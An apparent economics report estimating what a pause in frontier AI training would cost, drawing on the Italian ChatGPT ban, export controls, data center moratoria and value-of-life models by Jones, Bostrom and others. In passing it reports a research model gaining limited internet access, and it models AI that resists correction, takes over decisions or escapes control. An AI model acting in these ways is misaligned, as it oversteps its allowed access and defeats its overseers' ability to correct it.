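People tend to spend less when their shares lose value, and economists disagree about how much. At the low end is Furman's estimate of 1 cent a year for each dollar lost, as reported by Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, uses 2 cents. Econbrowser uses an estimate of 2.7 cents from two economists at the Bank of France, and Baker uses 3. The table applies these figures to McCluskey's market falls, with American GDP at $31.5 trillion:

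| Spending lost per dollar of share value | With $20.0 trillion lost | With $12.7 trillion lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $200 billion (0.6% of GDP) | $127 billion (0.4%) |
| 2 cents | $400 billion (1.3%) | $254 billion (0.8%) |
| 2.7 cents | $541 billion (1.7%) | $343 billion (1.1%) |
| 3 cents | $601 billion (1.9%) | $381 billion (1.2%) |

These are yearly amounts, and they are probably a little too high for the United States because foreigners own some of the shares.

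Baker calculates that a 30 percent market fall, slightly larger than McCluskey's, would cut consumption by $720 billion. Baker thinks that this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. If Furman's estimate of 1 cent is right, a recession is much less likely.

Furman argues that share values have soared since the pandemic, yet consumption is not especially high as a share of GDP. Baker replies that people may have spent their gains on houses, which the statistics count as investment. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, disagree with Furman more directly, finding that consumption has become more sensitive to share prices over time and that a fall of 25 percent or more would cause a historically large drop in consumption. The range of 2 to 3 cents seems more likely than 1 cent, because many things besides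 share prices affect consumption's share of GDP.

The Federal Reserve could offset some of this loss by cutting interest rates. In November 2026 it was still raising them because inflation was above its target, and a fall in spending would have helped bring inflation down. The loss is also small compared with many estimates of forgone output. At 2.7 cents per dollar of lost market value, a $20 trillion market fall would cost about $540 billion in a year. In the earlier example in which AI adds 2 percentage points to growth, a one-year delay costs $5.5 trillion over ten years.

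### The share falls of October and November 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the fall of 2026, though not because of a pause. In one November week the Nasdaq, an American exchange that lists many technology companies, fell 10 percent, its steepest drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Croucher blames high interest rates, doubts about valuations after Anthropic went public, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent that week, even though it had just reported quarterly revenue more than double that of a year earlier.

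Shareholders lost trillions of dollars when share prices fell, but AI models were just as useful to customers afterward. The fall is therefore a test of how lost share value alone affects the economy.

So far there is little sign of wider damage. The Bank of England reported in late November that swings in expectations about AI profits had made markets volatile, but that little of the trouble had spread from one market to another. Shares outside technology held up better. EconoTimes' *Ten Consumer Discretionary Stocks Fell the Most in November* (2026) puts the S&P 500's fall in November at 3.7 percent.

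The effect on spending is not yet known. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley on consumer spending, inflation, and AI shopping risk in 2027* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted American consumer spending grew by close to 3 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, but those quarters ended before the fall in share prices. If people cut annual spending by 1 to 3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, a lasting loss of $4 trillion would reduce spending by $40 billion to $120 billion a year, or 0.1 to 0.4 percent of GDP. An effect that small would be hard to separate from ordinary changes in spending.

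This makes the episode a weak test of a pause. McCluskey's market fall is five times as large, and it would come just as chip orders collapsed and some data centers lost their main use. Lenders could probably cope with one of these shocks more easily than with all three at once.

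## What bans, export controls and delays have cost so far

Nobody has halted frontier training worldwide, so every estimate of a pause's full cost comes from an economic model. But governments have blocked an AI product, barred companies from selling advanced technology to some buyers, and delayed the construction of data centers. These measures were much narrower than a pause, but they allowed researchers to compare the people and firms affected with similar ones that were not.

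### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. OpenAI restored service on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data in training. The ban came without warning and applied in only one country, so economists could compare Italians with neighbors who still had ChatGPT.

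Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

The 50 percent refers only to releases, which are versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the developers who listed an organization on their profile published one, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error is wide enough that the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Broader measures of these developers' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organization.

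Many Italians found ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 10 percent higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably spent those two days looking for a way back to ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain, followed more than 36,000 developers, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Their main measure was whether a developer produced anything on GitHub on a given day. They also recorded whether the developer closed an issue (a reported bug or a request). In the table, an asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to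 chance, though some only just pass the statistical test.

| Developers | Produced something on an average day | Effect of the ban | Closed an issue on an average day | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.62 points | 1.42% | −0.45 points* |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.93 points* | 0.89% | −0.17 points |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.79 points | 1.98% | −0.77 points* |

For developers as a whole, the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent in the share who produced something, but they closed nearly a third fewer issues. Less experienced developers became more productive, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023 and beginners could not spot the mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions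 were incorrect. Losing today's much better coding tools could have a very different effect.

Developers also kept access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, so the study measures the loss of one product rather than of all AI help with programming.

### A 9 percent share loss that outlasted the ban

Investors reacted more strongly than developers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) rated Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or improve, and matched them with companies elsewhere in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9 percent worse. Small and new companies suffered most. The shares had not noticeably rebounded two months after ChatGPT returned.

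Lost work cannot explain a 9 percent fall. If the ban wiped out a whole month's profit, a company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose 1/180 of its value, or about 0.6 percent. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have shaken investors' confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because they expected more regulation. If so, most of the fall reflects the expected cost of future restrictions rather than the cost of the ban itself.

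The 9 percent is also a gap between two groups of companies, so it cannot be scaled up into a national loss. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this may be because the ban protected large listed companies from small private rivals, but they caution that nobody can say accurately how the market would have moved without the ban.

The ban did slow some people's work. Financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues reported in a later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), that forecasts also became less accurate. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, which may be why analysts could not get around the ban as easily as programmers working at home.

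### What export controls cost American suppliers

The United States bars its companies from selling certain advanced technologies to selected Chinese firms. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines the effect on the American suppliers. They stopped selling to the Chinese customers, as the government intended, but had trouble finding new customers at home or in friendly countries. The report estimates that together the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives the average loss as $857 million per supplier, which implies about 150 suppliers.

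An earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reported that the suppliers' profitability and employment fell along with their share prices. It also found that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that suppliers avoided new Chinese customers because they feared these customers would pass the technology to a restricted firm. A compute cap with unclear limits could have a similar effect if developers stayed well below it to be safe.

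The $130 billion loss covers controls on several kinds of technology, not only chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a memo on semiconductor controls from a Washington research organization, relies on the same New York Fed study, so it is not separate evidence. The full $130 billion is less than 1 percent of the $20 trillion market fall that McCluskey predicts for a two-year pause.

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within earlier US limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the US government suddenly began to require a license for it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship $2.5 billion of orders. Adding the two figures would count some chips twice.

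Part of Nvidia's charge was a real loss to the economy, because factories had already used materials and labor to make chips that had few other buyers. A government could avoid much of this waste by announcing a limit well in advance.

### One data center, one year late

Some restraints delay a data center rather than close off its market. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated what such a delay costs the owner. They developed their model at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organization, to explain where companies choose to build.

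The model values a 100-megawatt data center filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips from its revenue, building costs, electricity and taxes over 12 years, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end, all discounted at about 6 percent a year. A typical American center is worth roughly $10 billion on this measure. Opening a year late reduces that by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent. That is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled ($441 million) or if typical state tax breaks disappeared ($338 million).

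Nearly all of the $550 million is the cost of waiting. An owner who receives $10 billion of value a year late loses $566 million at a discount rate of 6 percent. In the model, the owner also buys the chips later, so the center eventually produces as much as it would have without the delay.

A data center that already had its chips would lose much more if it stood idle. At full capacity, the center in the model earns nearly $200 million a month, so it would lose up to $2.4 billion in revenue over an idle year, minus what it saved on electricity. But a pause in training would rarely leave a whole center idle, because the owner could use the chips for inference.

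The $550 million figure also applies to one data center opening late while all the others open on time. If every new center were late, computing power would be scarcer and its price would rise. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 5 percent more revenue raises a center's value by about 8.5 percent. At that ratio, a price rise of 3 to 4 percent would fully compensate the owner for a year's delay. Customers would bear the cost instead, because they would pay more for less computing.

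Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. They want democracies to build data centers faster, and they oppose a national moratorium.

### State and local moratoria

By March 2026, more than 100 communities in 12 states had temporarily banned new data centers, according to a count by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (quoted in Reason, 2026). New York followed in July with the first statewide moratorium. It lasts up to a year and covers proposed facilities that could draw at least 50 megawatts and did not yet have complete permit applications (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have stopped a $550 million project to turn a closed mill into a data center (Fortune, 2026).

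Carnegie estimates that an owner who had to wait a full year to open a 100-megawatt data center in New York would lose about $550 million. The loss would be smaller if the owner could quickly build in another state.

Economists have estimated the cost to the state itself in Wisconsin and Ohio, and they disagree about whether there is one. Guo and Seshadri (2026), in *Winning the AI Race*, modeled a proposed two-year moratorium in Wisconsin that would exempt projects already under way. That leaves $9.6 billion of pending and paused projects, and they assume that half of this investment would never come to the state. Over ten years, Wisconsin would then lose:

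- **Construction:** about $0.58 billion of value added. Buildings account for 40 percent of the $4.8 billion of lost investment, 60 percent of that work would take place in the state, and half of its price is value added.
- **Operations:** about $0.61 billion. The data centers would eventually have added $92 million a year to the state's output.

The moratorium's total cost is about $1.2 billion, but this depends mostly on one $8 billion project in Janesville, which needed approval in a local referendum. If voters rejected the project anyway, the cost would be only $0.2 billion.

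Some of this loss would fall on people outside Wisconsin, because the operations figure includes the profits of data center owners, many of whom live elsewhere. The state would also save about $48 million a year in tax exemptions, though Guo and Seshadri note that it could save the same money by ending new exemptions and letting the projects go ahead.

Scioto Analysis' *Data Center Policy in Ohio* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that a ban on new data centers would leave Ohio better off than its current policy. The firm expects data centers to bring the state a net benefit of only $2.4 billion between 2027 and 2034 under that policy. Air pollutants that harm local health account for about $41 billion of the $62 billion in costs, and higher electricity bills for another $16 billion. Most of the jobs that data centers bring to a county come with the first ones built there, so a ban would keep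 most of the employment benefits while avoiding some of the costs.

Guo and Seshadri's $1.2 billion figure leaves out pollution and electricity prices, which largely explains the disagreement. But the Ohio result is sensitive to its assumptions. When Scioto Analysis varied the main ones 10,000 times, the median outcome under current policy was a net loss of $6.7 billion. The firm says its results depend heavily on how many jobs data centers create.

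Neither study's summary names a sponsor. Guo and Seshadri, who work at a University of Wisconsin research center, argue in their paper for building data centers as long as the owners pay the full cost of the electricity the centers use.

Neither study puts much value on the uses of the computing. In Scioto Analysis's estimate for 2013 to 2026, wages make up $75 billion of the $77 billion in benefits, leaving at most $2 billion for everything else, including any value to the people who use the data centers. A state government may reasonably give that value little weight, since most users live elsewhere and could be served from another state, but losing it is the main cost of a pause.

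### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company does not seem to have disclosed what either pause cost.

As a rough estimate based on the revenue in the Carnegie model, if OpenAI had left 100 megawatts of chips idle, it would have wasted about $90 million of computing in two weeks and about $70 million in the 11 days of the second pause. The actual waste per 100 megawatts was probably smaller, because the company could have used the chips for other work. These figures exclude any sales OpenAI lost to competitors because its next model came later. Those sales would be a loss to OpenAI, but customers who switched would still have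 had a good model.

### From disruption to forgone growth

Most of these losses were smaller for the world than for the people who bore them, because someone else could take over the work. Guo and Seshadri write that a data center blocked in Wisconsin is "more likely to move than disappear". Italian programmers could use another tool or hide their location. If every country paused at once, nobody could get a better model from somewhere else, so scaling a local loss up to the world economy would not give the cost of a global pause.

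A pause could also be less disruptive at first than some of these measures. Italy took away a tool that people were already using, but most proposed pauses would leave existing models in place, so most businesses might notice little change in the first few weeks. The Italian ban and the license requirement for Nvidia's chip also took companies by surprise, whereas governments would probably negotiate a pause for months before it began.

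The larger cost would build up later, as people went without models that would otherwise have been trained. None of these studies could observe that loss, because frontier developers kept releasing better models throughout. Export controls come closest to a test, since they are meant to hold back Chinese developers for years. To measure the loss from these controls, economists would have to estimate how much better Chinese models would be with unrestricted chips, and how much more Chinese businesses would produce with those models. Crosignani and colleagues measured only what American suppliers lost.

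## Weighing the cost against delayed cures and avoided catastrophe

The estimates so far are gross costs. They include the output lost because of a pause, but not the deaths it might prevent or cause. The net cost is lower if a pause makes a catastrophe less likely, and higher if it delays cures for diseases. To compare these effects with lost output, economists convert the risk of death into money.

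### What people pay to avoid small risks

If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use a figure of about that size when they write safety rules. *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026) gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at that value.

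*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same method to the risk that AI kills everyone. A person who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. This single payment, which protects all the years the person has left, is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over the next two decades, it comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

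Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. Jones admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. Standard values of life would have justified much more. An earlier paper by Jones and two coauthors found that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a Covid mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

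### When safety spending pays for itself

In Jones's model, people spend part of their income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end. The equations imply that spending anything at all is worthwhile only if:

**T × −ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ × L > 1**

- T is the number of years of spending, 10 in the baseline.
- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, assumed to be one half.
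- φ is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, also one half.
- δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, 1 percent.
- L is the value of a person's remaining life ten years from now, about 120 years of consumption.

With these values the left side is 4.2, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. Jones tests a wide range of assumptions and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Jones repeats that conclusion in the abstract of a later National Bureau of Economic Research version, and Wolfers cites it when suggesting that the United States could spend more than $300 billion a year on AI safety.

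The baseline result in the January 2025 version seems too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output, yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years. The units are probably mismatched, because spending in the model lasts ten years while the value of life is measured in single years of consumption.

Dropping the T from the condition corrects this and lowers the left side to 0.42, so at a 1 percent risk the best policy is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Jones's original shares now apply to risks ten times as high, with 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Risks of 5 and 10 percent are the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. The case for heavy spending therefore holds for anyone who accepts the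 survey, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, unless they also value future generations or think safety money achieves more than Jones assumes.

### From safety spending to a pause

Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The same reasoning justifies a pause only if three further conditions hold. The pause must lower the total chance of a catastrophe, which it will not do if developers resume a year later knowing no more about safety than before. The reduction must be worth more than the lost output, and there must be no cheaper way to achieve the same reduction.

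The second condition is easy to put in numbers. If each of 340 million Americans would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, then one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion. Dividing the earlier cost estimates by that figure shows how much safer a pause would have to make the country:

| Policy | Cost | Reduction in extinction risk that would match it |
|---|---|---|
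| One-year delay, if AI adds 0.1 points to growth | $0.25 trillion | 0.007 points |
| One-year delay, if AI adds 2 points | $5.5 trillion | 0.16 points |
| Ban on autonomous AI through 2045, in RAND's model | $38–88 trillion | 1.1–2.6 points |
| One-year delay, if AI adds 28 points | $251 trillion | 7.4 points |

The last figure is probably too high, because people who expect to be many times richer would also pay more to stay alive. Even so, a person who thinks the risk is 10 percent and that a year of extra research would lower it to 9.8 percent should accept the delay in the second row.

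Delayed cures raise these thresholds. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a one-year delay in AI kept medicine from preventing a tenth of a year's deaths, 300,000 more people would die, a loss valued at $3 trillion. The threshold in the second row would then rise from 0.16 to 0.25 points.

The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Spending one percent of American GDP on safety would cost about $315 billion a year, so the $5.5 trillion cost of the delay would cover about 17 years of that spending. If the spending would reduce risk as much as a pause, the pause would be wasteful. A pause makes more sense if safety research depends more on time than on money, for example because researchers must study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

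### How much risk faster growth could justify

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), an earlier paper by Jones, estimates how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The acceptable risk falls from about 33 percent to 2 percent or less as people become more risk-averse.

A simple version of the problem gives the same range. Suppose AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year, but each year it runs carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Society can switch it off at any time and keep what it has gained. Running AI for another year is then worth the risk only while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start, that multiple rises toward ten as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them.

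How fast it rises depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion in RAND's calculation, which also describes how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

| γ | Years before society stops | Consumption by then | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists often set γ at about 2, as Jones's later paper does. At that value, people would stop after less than five years, no matter how rich another few decades could make them.

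The acceptable risk rises again if AI also cuts mortality. Extra years of life do not lose their value as people get richer, so a planner can weigh them directly against the years that extinction would take. If AI doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years and did nothing else, a person who discounts the future at 1 percent a year would accept a one-time risk of death of up to 36 percent. Jones calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking for this reason.

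### A planner who would rather do without

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stricter conclusion about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if that risk cannot be eliminated.

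The result depends on whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, and there is one when γ is above 1. In the example above with a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only 17 percent better than it is now. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that improvement, so AI can only bring it sooner.

Suppose AI raises growth from 2 to 30 percent a year forever but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With a discount rate of 1 percent and a year of life again worth six years of consumption, a person with a γ of 1 would accept a risk of up to 78 percent. The limit falls to about 4 percent with a γ of 2 and 1.4 percent with a γ of 3. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that their result fails only if utility has no upper limit. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

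They also split the risk into four steps: transformative AI arrives (with probability p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), or its goals start out well but go wrong later and it resists correction (p₄). The chance of doom is:

**p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄**

If every step has a probability of one half, the total is 19 percent. A pause that let researchers halve p₃ would reduce the total only to 16 percent, because AI systems that started out well could still go wrong. Halving p₄ as well would reduce it to 11 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, and Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps.

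They also argue that a true growth explosion requires AI to take over the main decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, anyone who uses the $251 trillion in the earlier table as the cost of a delay must also accept that the fast path involves an AI takeover. A slower path under human control would have a lower risk and a smaller gain, so a pause would cost less.

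### Bostrom's case against waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay harms people who are already alive. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease, and that superintelligence might cure both. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

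The first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. With aging cured, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 percent a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

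Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives 0.029, so a launch is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 2.9 percent, which means the risk of death is below about 97 percent.

The highest acceptable risk is so high because success would give people 35 times as many years as they would otherwise have. If AI medicine added only 20 years, people would have 60 years with success instead of 1,400, compared with 40 without it, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Bostrom also considers the case where people value their thousandth year of life less than their next year, which makes them more cautious.

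### How long to wait for safer AI

A choice between now and never leaves out the reason for a pause, which is that waiting could make AI safer. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress. The risk starts at p and falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The best delay is:

**t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here r is the rate at which the risk falls (strictly, −ln(1 − g), where g is the yearly fraction). The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best policy is to launch immediately. It yields these delays:

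| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In most cases, the best delay is less than five years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the work finishes quickly, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is steady but slow.

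The formula also implies that people should launch once the risk falls to a certain level, which does not depend on the starting risk. That level is 19 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and about 3 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year. A short delay in the table can therefore end with a launch that is still very dangerous.

When Bostrom adds discounting of future years to the model, the best delay gets longer, but a large improvement in the quality of life can reverse that effect. People with fewer years left should want to launch sooner. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under the formula is four years for someone with 60 years left and zero for someone with ten years left.

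A more detailed version separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, from the time between its arrival and wide use. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive in the first weeks or months after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and get help from it. In many scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come earlier if the system kept passing safety tests during the pause, and later if it kept failing them.

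In this version, a halt to training today would come too early, since each year of delay would cost as much as it would later but improve safety less. But the plan works only if developers can still stop once they have AGI. Bostrom notes that a company can pause alone only while it is ahead, and that current leads are a few months. In Gan's model, a late pause increases the danger if the lab keeps using its powerful AI during the pause.

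### The death rate behind the short delays

Bostrom's formula assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. For people to have an average of 40 years left to live, that chance has to be 2.5 percent. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and decades from death. The formula therefore overstates the death rate in the first few years of waiting by more than a factor of three.

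Using the actual death rate hardly affects the 97 percent threshold, which depends only on life expectancy, but it greatly changes the delays. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for people aging while they wait. If the risk falls by half each year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to a little over four.

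How long people live after a launch matters about as much. If success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the best delay in the first of these cases is 11 years, even at Bostrom's high death rate. So the recommendation to wait no more than a few years holds only if either safety research is very fast or the starting risk is lower, and if medicine comes close to ending aging.

Better medicine from other sources would also reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent. With that treatment, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would without it. Casar and others say they want a pause that leaves room for medical AI, which would keep some chance of such a treatment.

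### People the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects most to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later, and Bostrom's earlier work treated this as the main reason to avoid it. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that the model does not account for them.

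Including future generations in the formula makes the best delay much longer. With a 20 percent starting risk, 10 percent yearly progress and Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is eight months when only people alive today count. It rises to seven years if all future generations together count as much as the long lives that people alive today would gain, and to 28 years if future generations count ten times that much.

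Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences the model assumes. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Changing the model's numbers would not resolve the consent objection, which makes it different in kind from the objection about future generations.

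Bostrom answers some of this by limiting what he claims. His paper considers only the moral perspective of existing people, leaving the interests of possible future generations for later work, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also addresses concern for others, arguing that people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance those who want speed for their parents' sake. Häggström regards the limits on scope as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it as advice.

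Häggström's complaint is partly justified, since the paper's conclusion does offer a practical slogan. But counting only existing people is close to how governments usually value lives, and Jones's baseline does the same. A more important gap is that the model includes no outcome worse than death. If AI could leave people alive under permanent oppression, the acceptable risk would be lower even for someone who cares only about their own future.

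Bostrom also lists ways a pause could fail, which any estimate should count as costs. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept another when they needed it. An exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military programs. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and so cost as much as a ban, because each new group of officials might prefer to wait a little longer.

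### Why investors' losses hardly change the balance

Wolfers argues that the trillions of dollars investors might lose in a slowdown have "too few zeros" to matter much. He thinks that if AI can produce better AI, the possible gains and the cost of a disaster would be in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. In *One Quadrillion Dollars*, Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) roughly calculate that if AI permanently raised American productivity by 50 percent, it would add $15 trillion a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that income would be worth about $300 trillion today.

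The $20 trillion market fall that McCluskey predicts is one-fifteenth of that sum. If each life is valued at $10 million, Americans would pay the same $20 trillion to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points.

Wolfers's argument shows that share prices should not decide whether to pause, but it does not favor either side, because both the gains and the danger are enormous. It also applies only if AI becomes very powerful. If AI adds just 0.1 percentage points to growth and poses little danger, a $20 trillion fall in share prices would be far larger than either the gains or the danger. However, much of that fall would then happen even without a pause, as investors learned that they had expected too much.

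The table shows how changing one assumption can reverse each conclusion. In the two rows on delay, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Verdict | Assumption that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: a 1 percent risk justifies heavy safety spending | The value of life and the spending use the same units of time | Spending pays only above a risk of about 2.4 percent |
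| Jones's 2024 paper: accept a 33 percent risk for fast growth | γ is 3 instead of 1 | Accept about 2 percent, or much more if AI also cuts mortality |
| Growiec and Prettner: refuse transformative AI if the extinction risk remains | Greater wealth can improve life without limit | The gains can outweigh the risk |
| Bostrom: launch now rather than never at any risk below 97 percent | AI adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | Launch only below 33 percent |
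| Bostrom: wait eight months | People die at today's actual rate | Wait about ten years |
| Bostrom: wait eight months | Future generations count ten times as much as existing people's gains | Wait 28 years |
| Wolfers: investors' losses are too small to matter | AI turns out to be an ordinary technology | Investors' losses exceed both the gains and the danger |

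## When rival states would accept the cost in an agreement

A government deciding whether to join a pause will look at what its own country gains and loses, not at the cost to the world. It will join voluntarily only if it expects to be no worse off inside the agreement than outside it. This participation condition can be written as:

**Forgone output + monitoring cost ≤ value of lower risk + value of the rival's restraint + compensation**

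Each term is relative to what would happen without the agreement, which for rivals is probably a race. The value of the rival's restraint is what a state gains because its rival stops too, minus the advantage the state would have gained by racing. This value is positive for a state that expects to fall behind and negative for one that expects to pull ahead. Compensation can be money, chips or access to the other side's models.

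A state that pauses alone gives up as much output as it would in a mutual pause, but the danger falls less because its rival keeps building. The rival also gains ground. A government can therefore sensibly refuse to pause alone and still accept a mutual pause.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarizes a game-theory paper on when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Unlike a missile, which mainly harms the enemy, a superintelligence that escapes control also threatens its developer. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent and a race would otherwise end in victory, racing has a negative expected value when the disaster is more than four times as bad as the victory is good. The essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

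An agreement is harder to sign when states expect more from AI, because they give up more output by joining. It is also harder to keep, because each state has more to gain from a breakout, in which it secretly restarts development while its rival keeps the agreement.

### An illustration with two states

Two imaginary states, Leader and Follower, each produce $30 trillion a year and are considering a one-year pause. Forgone output comes from the earlier example, in which AI raises growth for ten years and the discount rate is 5 percent. As before, each state values one percentage point of extinction risk at $34 trillion. The other numbers are invented:

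- A mutual pause lowers the risk by 0.3 points, which is worth $10.2 trillion to each state.
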